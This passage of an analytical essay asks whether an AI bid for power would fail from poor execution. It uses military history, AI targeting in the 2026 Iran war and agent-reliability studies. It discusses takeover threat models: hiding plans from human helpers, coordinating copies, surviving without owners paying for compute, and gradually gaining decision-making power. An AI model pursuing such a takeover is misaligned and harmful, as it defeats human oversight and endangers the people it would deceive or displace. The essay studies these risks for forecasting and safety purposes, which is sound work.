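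Large quantities are often easier to predict than details. Gallitelli cites work by Christopher Lawrence, who used a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 to show that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates are useful in judging how battles will go. Lawrence also stresses morale, training and surprise, which are much harder to measure. The German staff of 1941 could have calculated how its plan would fare against twice as many Soviet divisions as it expected, even though it could not have predicted where the Red Army would counter-attack.

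This also weakens the argument from forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that nobody can predict whether a government will fall much better than a skilled team can. But a planner could still notice that the whole campaign depended on the government falling, and prepare for it to survive. Russia's planners needed a backup plan more than they needed a better forecast.

False reports are a more serious problem, because a planner who relies on them may change his plan in the wrong direction. He can compare several sources, as Moltke could have done by sending an officer to check on the Sixth Army. But this works only if the sources are independent and at least some of the people reporting have no reason to lie.

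A better planner could have prevented most of the failures in the table, which supports the first view. But in several campaigns, noticing the decisive flaw would have let the attacker avoid defeat without making victory possible, which supports the second. For example, a correct estimate of Soviet reserves would have given Germany a good reason not to invade the Soviet Union, but would not have enabled it to win.

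### AI in military planning

Armies already use AI for parts of this work. The main American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen. More than 100,000 personnel used it as of September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). According to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Maven picks the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how it should attack and with what weapons (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

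The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested this speed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in late November, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and says the targeting systems do not address whether more strikes lead to success. The war is evidence that faster targeting does not make up for a poor choice of goal, but weak evidence about what an AI could do if someone asked it to choose the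 goal.

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes a case closer to strategic design. His team used language models, including Anthropic's Claude, while planning a real campaign to transform the command. He reports that the models quickly produced well-organised descriptions of the command's purpose, but each failed somewhere, usually because it favoured one of the command's roles over the others. The planners learned from comparing these failures and advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one scheme.

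Denzel worries that a tidy plan can hide that nobody has decided what matters most. He argues that no algorithm can make that decision, because a commander has to impose priorities and answer for them. His evidence comes from one headquarters and the models it had by early 2026, but his argument is mainly about authority. A staff assistant should not decide which of its commander's aims gives way, but an AI pursuing its own aim would already have a priority.

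### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives a toll of at least 175. American officials have told several news organisations that the missile was American.

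The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the American target database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, an analyst noted the change in 2019, but the tool the analyst used was not linked to the target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years late.

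There were also more general warnings. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, for CNN, reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said they did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. By the definitions in the table, this was a known failure.

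How much AI contributed is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list for years, so finding it did not require AI. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. American officials told *The New York Times* much the same.

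Later reports gave AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the unreleased Pentagon inquiry, which lists heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems alongside old intelligence and too little time. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

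These accounts are compatible. AI may have had no part in listing the school as a target, and people may still have checked less carefully because they trusted the software to catch old errors. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's combat system labelled it a fighter.

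Accounts also differ on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents and Maven suggested the targets. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, though Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

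A planner who could read every database at once would probably have found the analyst's note, which supports the case for better planning. But the commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings in their own software, and might have done so even with more warnings.

### Seeing a flaw and being able to fix it

The German supply staff had the same experience in 1941, when Halder conceded that Eckstein's supply figures were worrying but pressed on. A more skilled supply officer might have produced better figures, but Halder did not reject the ones he had. An AI much better than Eckstein at persuasion might have changed Halder's mind, but one that was better only at logistics probably would not have.

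In seven of the ten known failures in the table, the person who knew about the problem was not the one making the decision. The Iran rescue and Market Garden are typical. In the Iran rescue, the helicopter pilots lacked a forecast that their own weather team could have given them. Before Market Garden, the signals officers had no say in where the paratroopers would land. A commander who did his own planning and had access to everything his side knew would have closed most of these gaps between knowledge and decision.

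The man in charge already knew about the other three problems, which were the command of the two right-wing armies in 1914, the autumn mud and the road to Arnhem. The commanders who bypassed the alerts before Minab had the information and the authority to act on it. Having one agent both plan and command therefore does not help if that agent wants the operation too much to take the warning seriously. A very capable AI might judge its own chances more objectively than these men did, but intelligence alone does not guarantee that.

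Combining the two roles can also make the information worse, because people hesitate to contradict someone who both made the plan and controls their careers, as they did with Putin before the invasion of Ukraine. Cohen describes a similar pressure in Washington. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted the president by concluding that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, and its director later lost his job. As of early July 2026, nobody had asked the agency for the detailed review that normally follows a strike like the one on Minab. One American official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. A commander can reduce this problem by rewarding people who report bad news or by having a separate team look for flaws in his plans, but only if he wants the criticism.

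Authority does not remove shortages either, because a ruler can order more trucks but factories need time to build them. Often the only solution available in time was to attempt less. In 1941 that would have meant calling off the invasion of the Soviet Union, and neither Hitler nor Halder was inclined to do that.

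## What the cases predict about an AI's plan to gain power

An AI that planned better than any general staff would still have to carry out its plans. It would not have to supply horses or settle rivalries between generals, but it would depend on deliveries, reports of distant events and people who might resist. There is also direct evidence of how well AI systems execute, because companies and researchers already give long tasks to AI agents (programs that work on a computer with little supervision) and record how often the agents finish them.

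### Execution with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a very simple task to separate execution from planning. Language models received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied all the necessary knowledge, any mistake was one of execution.

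Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within fifteen turns in more than half of its runs.

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects an error. The longest task it can complete with probability s is then:

number of steps = ln s ÷ ln p

A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step completes a 69-step task half the time, while one that is 99.9 per cent accurate completes a 693-step task just as often. This is the Iran rescue calculation in reverse, and it means that an improvement too small to notice on short tasks can make much longer ones possible.

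The models in the experiment did worse than this, because their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of each model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The higher that share, the more mistakes the model made next, even if it was a larger model. But for models trained to reason before answering, accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

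Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These models date from 2025, and several generations have followed.

Unlike a war, the addition task had no opponent, no missing information and no need to change the plan. Sinha and colleagues regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Still, the experiment found a failure purely of execution, and a change in the models largely removed it. Human armies have never improved a basic skill such as marching a hundredfold in a year, so the persistence of friction in them is weak evidence that AI systems will keep their present faults.

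### Failure rates on longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. In Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decay. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, then:

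chance of finishing a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

On this model, an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third of h in length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. By Ord's formula, a 12-hour horizon would mean 80 per cent reliability on tasks of just under four hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about ten minutes. The agent would complete a 120-hour task, three working weeks for a person, about once in a thousand attempts.

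Other analysts have fitted a more flexible curve, in which a number κ sets how the failure rate changes with length:

chance of finishing a task of length t = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's model when κ is 1. When κ is lower, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. The table's values of κ below 1 come from earlier work cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

| κ | Where it comes from | Chance of finishing a task ten times as long as h |
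|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ord's 2025 model | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | Upper value for leading AI models | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | Lower value for leading AI models | 6% |
| 0.37 | Humans | 20% |

So AI agents may complete long plans more often than a constant failure rate implies, though people's success rates still fall more slowly beyond their own 50 per cent horizon. Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

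Zhao shows that these curves are inconclusive because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. If half of all tasks carry a 10 per cent risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 50 per cent risk, 30 per cent of attempts fail in the first hour. Most of those failures are on hard tasks, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones. The share of remaining attempts that fail therefore drops to 24 per cent in the second hour and 19 per cent in the third, even though the risk within each task stays the same.

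Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task of that length had the success rate in Ord's formula, all six runs would have the same result on no more than about 7 per cent of tasks, but they did on about two-thirds. Success therefore depends heavily on something other than task length.

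Zhao used such repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within a task. For the five leading models in METR's first set of data, the rate appeared to rise, which would be bad for long plans. But this finding depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and the same pattern would appear if the time a task takes humans were a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI.

None of these limits has lasted long. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and found that individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. METR warns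 that its older set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI agents have performed less well in actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Results also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

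The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons projected from METR's benchmark, at 80 per cent success, are 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. His central estimate for real work at OpenAI works out at about 12 minutes. The ratios depend partly on his projection, because METR had not directly measured the newest models. Some of the tasks that researchers give the models may also be impossible for anyone.

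Naam's estimate also fits badly with a constant failure rate. By Ord's formula, an agent that succeeds at 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks would succeed at about 4 per cent of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents managed 46 per cent of tasks around that length. They seem to do some kinds of long task well and to struggle with other kinds of work even when the task is short. An AI with a long plan would need nearly every kind of work, and the kind it did worst could delay the rest, as supply did for the German army.

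METR found a similar unevenness in its own tests. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's staff to use. The staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

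### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most impressive example of large-scale AI execution comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, about a century for one agent. Few human organisations could divide that much work among so many members and finish it so quickly.

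Mathematics has a great advantage over war, though, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof and reject an agent's mistake before other agents build on it. Moltke had no such check on the Sixth Army's report of victory in 1914, and he relied on that report when directing his armies.

A checker also makes failures cheap. If one attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

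chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a valid proof, and the checker will identify it. The failed attempts don't change the problem. A commander with 10,000 plans, one of them excellent, would still have to choose which to try. He would learn whether he had chosen well only from the result, and the enemy would learn from it too.

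The way companies train AI widens the difference. As Newsroom America explains, much of AI's progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The method works best when a program can check the answer immediately, and much less well when success is hard to define or takes months to appear.

Some of the skill probably transfers. A checker can confirm a finished step, but it can't be used to predict which approach to a hard problem is worth a week's work, so the agents must have chosen some good approaches themselves. Parts of any large undertaking can also be checked, such as whether a piece of software runs. But nobody could check the parts that decided the campaigns in Russia and Ukraine, above all how the other side would react.

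### Timing and supply

At Suvla the British lost two days because their commanders were slow to decide. An AI would be unlikely to waste time in that way. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. But thinking fast shortens only part of a campaign:

total days = days of physical work and waiting + days of deciding ÷ speed-up

Suppose a human staff spends 40 days deciding and 60 days waiting for movements, deliveries and other people. An AI that decides five times as fast would need 68 days instead of 100, and one that decides a hundred times as fast would still need just over 60. Horrocks had to wait for a bridge at Zon, and faster decisions would not have got it built sooner.

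Defenders have similar delays, so the outcome depends on whether they can respond before the plan is complete. Governments often take weeks to agree, which would help an attacker, but they could use AI to speed up their decisions.

The supply problems in these campaigns apply less directly to an AI. Sending a program or a message a thousand kilometres costs almost nothing, so the truck arithmetic of 1941 applies only to computer chips, machine tools and other things that someone has to make and move. But AI also uses a lot of computing power. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A company paid for the 10,000 mathematical agents, but an AI that acted against its owner's wishes could not count on having its bills paid.

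Human helpers would be slow as well, because they sleep, ask questions and change their minds. They can also promise more than they deliver, as the Russian special services did before 2022.

### Communication and coordination

Copies of a model can exchange long, exact messages in seconds, and a copy could pass on everything it knew about a situation. Moltke relied on a lieutenant colonel with unwritten instructions and on officers who passed on a few lines. Better communication is probably the largest advantage an AI would have over the armies in these cases.

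Better communication would not make the messages true. The Sixth Army's exaggerated report reached Moltke without difficulty, and a false report could spread even faster among AI copies. In the experiment with rewritten records, models whose own history contained errors went on to make more, which suggests that a false report might lead the copies into further mistakes. The reasoning models resisted this, but they worked out each sum afresh without referring to earlier answers, whereas a commander has to rely on earlier reports.

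Coordination depends partly on whether commanders share the same aims. Kluck wanted to chase the French, while Bülow wanted his flank protected. Hitler and Halder disagreed about Moscow. Copies of one AI model might not disagree in this way, though this is an assumption. Copies that receive different instructions and see different parts of the situation could reach different conclusions about what to do next, as the Israeli brigades did in 1956.

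Copies of an AI that think alike can also fail on the same tasks. In METR's data, all the runs of a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, whereas about 60 per cent would be expected if the runs were independent. Zhao takes these figures from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The agreement may come from shared blind spots or from tasks that are too hard for the model. Either way, sending another copy helps less than one would expect.

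GPT-5's results suggest how much less copies help than independent attempts would. If six copies each had an independent 50 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 98 per cent of the time. But GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so six copies would have succeeded at no more than about two-thirds of them. Ten thousand copies might not have done much better, because one cause could stop them all, as the dust over Iran could stop all the helicopters.

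Soldiers in an army differ from one another more than copies of a single AI model do. When the American parachute drops in Normandy went wrong, the leaders of scattered groups decided for themselves what to do, and enough of them reached the causeways behind Utah Beach. An AI could get the same variety by using several different models, but their aims would be less unified.

### Secrecy

Secrecy kept the Russian army from preparing properly in 2022, and it would cause the same problem for any plan that the other side would stop if it knew. An AI might need to let fewer people in on the secret than an army of 50,000 would, which lowers the risk of a leak. But it would still have to decide what to tell anyone whose cooperation the plan depended on. They might refuse if it told them the truth, but if it told them nothing, they would give advice for the wrong purpose, like the Russian specialists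 who did not know what they were preparing for.

An AI could rehearse its plan in simulation, but a simulation contains only what its designer thought to include. The German manoeuvres before 1914 had the same weakness, because they relied on civilian telephones. AI systems seem to have a similar difficulty, since they do much better on tidy benchmarks than on messy real work at OpenAI. Nobody has measured how well an AI could prepare a large operation in secret, so this part of the comparison depends entirely on the human cases.

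### Recovery

Recovering well from mistakes can make up for a lot of poor execution. On a computer, an agent can often notice a mistake, go back to an earlier version and try again. The test by Sinha and colleagues gives no credit for this, so it may make models look less capable of long tasks than they are.

At present, much of the recovery from an agent's mistakes comes from people. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed a human to step in. People correct an agent in ordinary work because they want it to succeed, but many of them would try to stop it if it made a bid for power.

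A failed bid would also be hard to repeat, because it would warn everyone. The American rescue force faced this problem once it had stopped the bus at Desert One. So retrying would help AI agents least in an open struggle, though it helps them most in mathematics and programming.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo starts from three famous successes, whereas anyone who starts from famous defeats will expect execution to be hard. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire, each starting with a few hundred men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period with perhaps a thousand Portuguese.

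In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that a conqueror doesn't need more force than everyone else put together. The conquerors had better weapons, but he thinks their skill in strategy and diplomacy mattered too. They judged whom to befriend and when they could break their word, and they gained much of their strength during their campaigns. By the end, local allies made up about 98 per cent of Cortés's army.

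These expeditions depended much less on a timetable than the German armies of 1914 did. Cortés lost many men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in June 1520, but he found more allies and took the city the following year. He could recover from the defeat because so many peoples hated the Aztecs and because the Aztecs did not finish him off.

Critics object that smallpox and other diseases explain much of the invaders' success. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso, and that even after losing nine-tenths of its strength, an empire would have been far stronger than Cortés's few hundred men. The critics reply that a society that loses so many people can lose its ability to organise at all. The invaders also had horses, steel and, in Afonso's case, superior ships, which helped make up for their small numbers.

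These cases also have a selection problem. Kokotajlo argues that three such conquests by two neighbouring countries within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, so he did not pick them from a long list of failures. That is a fair point about those two neighbouring countries, but it does not give a success rate for small expeditions in general.

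Kokotajlo attributes the invaders' skill largely to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for about a century. An AI would have no practice at taking over a modern state, which is a reason to doubt that it would be as skilled. Kokotajlo can only suggest that greater intelligence might make up for the lack of practice.

### Coups

Coups provide better numbers because researchers have tried to count all of them, including the failures. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. They counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. Just under half of the attempts (227) succeeded.

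This is a high rate for plots that small groups prepared in secret and could hardly rehearse. Plotters work from inside the state and use an army that is already fed and equipped. They rarely have to defeat most of it, because many officers wait to see who is winning. An AI that people had already given a role in running large organisations would be more like these insiders than like an invading army.

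But the figure overstates a plot's chance of success. It includes only plotters who acted openly, not those who gave up or whom the police arrested first. A successful coup also takes over just one government, and the new ruler is usually a general or politician whom officials already know how to obey. No one knows whether they would obey an AI, or a person plainly acting for one.

### Influence without a campaign

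An AI could also gain power without anything like a military campaign. People might let it make more and more decisions because it made them well, until they could no longer manage without it. The outcome wouldn't depend on any single day or on finishing a step by a certain hour.

The East India Company is a partial precedent. It received its charter in 1600 as a trading firm, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. It fought battles on the way, but its rise did not depend on a single plan, and it survived many setbacks.

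Most of the lessons about execution matter much less in this case. Mistakes do little harm when there is time to correct them, and people would continue to step in and fix an agent's work, as they do now. An agent that finishes only half its tasks without help may fail at a secret operation and still be useful enough to gain responsibility every year. People could stop this by deciding to keep some powers for themselves, but that decision has little to do with friction.

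### If execution is the bottleneck

The two views about a sudden bid for power lead to different expectations, and researchers could test some of them before any such bid happens. The most direct test would give the same agent a long task twice, once with its own plan and once with a plan written by experts. If it failed about as often with the experts' plan as with its own, planning would not be the main obstacle.

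| What to observe | Expected if execution is the bottleneck | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with an expert's plan instead of its own | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Messy work compared with work a computer can check | The gap stays wide as models improve | The gap closes |
| Human help on long tasks | Agents continue to need it | Agents finish projects of many weeks alone, even when other people oppose them |
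| Copies of one model | They go on failing at the same tasks | They notice and repair one another's failures |
| Early bids for power by weaker systems | They fail partway, with a workable plan | They fail because the aim was hopeless, or the first known bid succeeds |

As of late 2026, the evidence in the second and third rows favours the execution view. But OpenAI's figure for unaided work doubled in seven months, and if it keeps rising at a similar rate, the third row could soon count against that view.

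If execution is hard, we should expect some failed attempts before any successful one, because weaker AI systems will exist before stronger ones and some may misjudge their chances. A lack of failed attempts would be only weak evidence that execution is not hard, because a weak system that judged its chances accurately would not try. Suppose a period without failed attempts has a 60 per cent probability if execution is the bottleneck and an 80 per cent probability if it is not. Someone who initially gave the bottleneck view a 50 per cent probability should lower it to 43 per cent after such a period.

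If an AI tries to gain power and fails, investigators could apply the counterfactual test and ask whether better execution would have saved the attempt. If it would have, the failure would support the execution view. It would also be a warning, since the next system might execute better.
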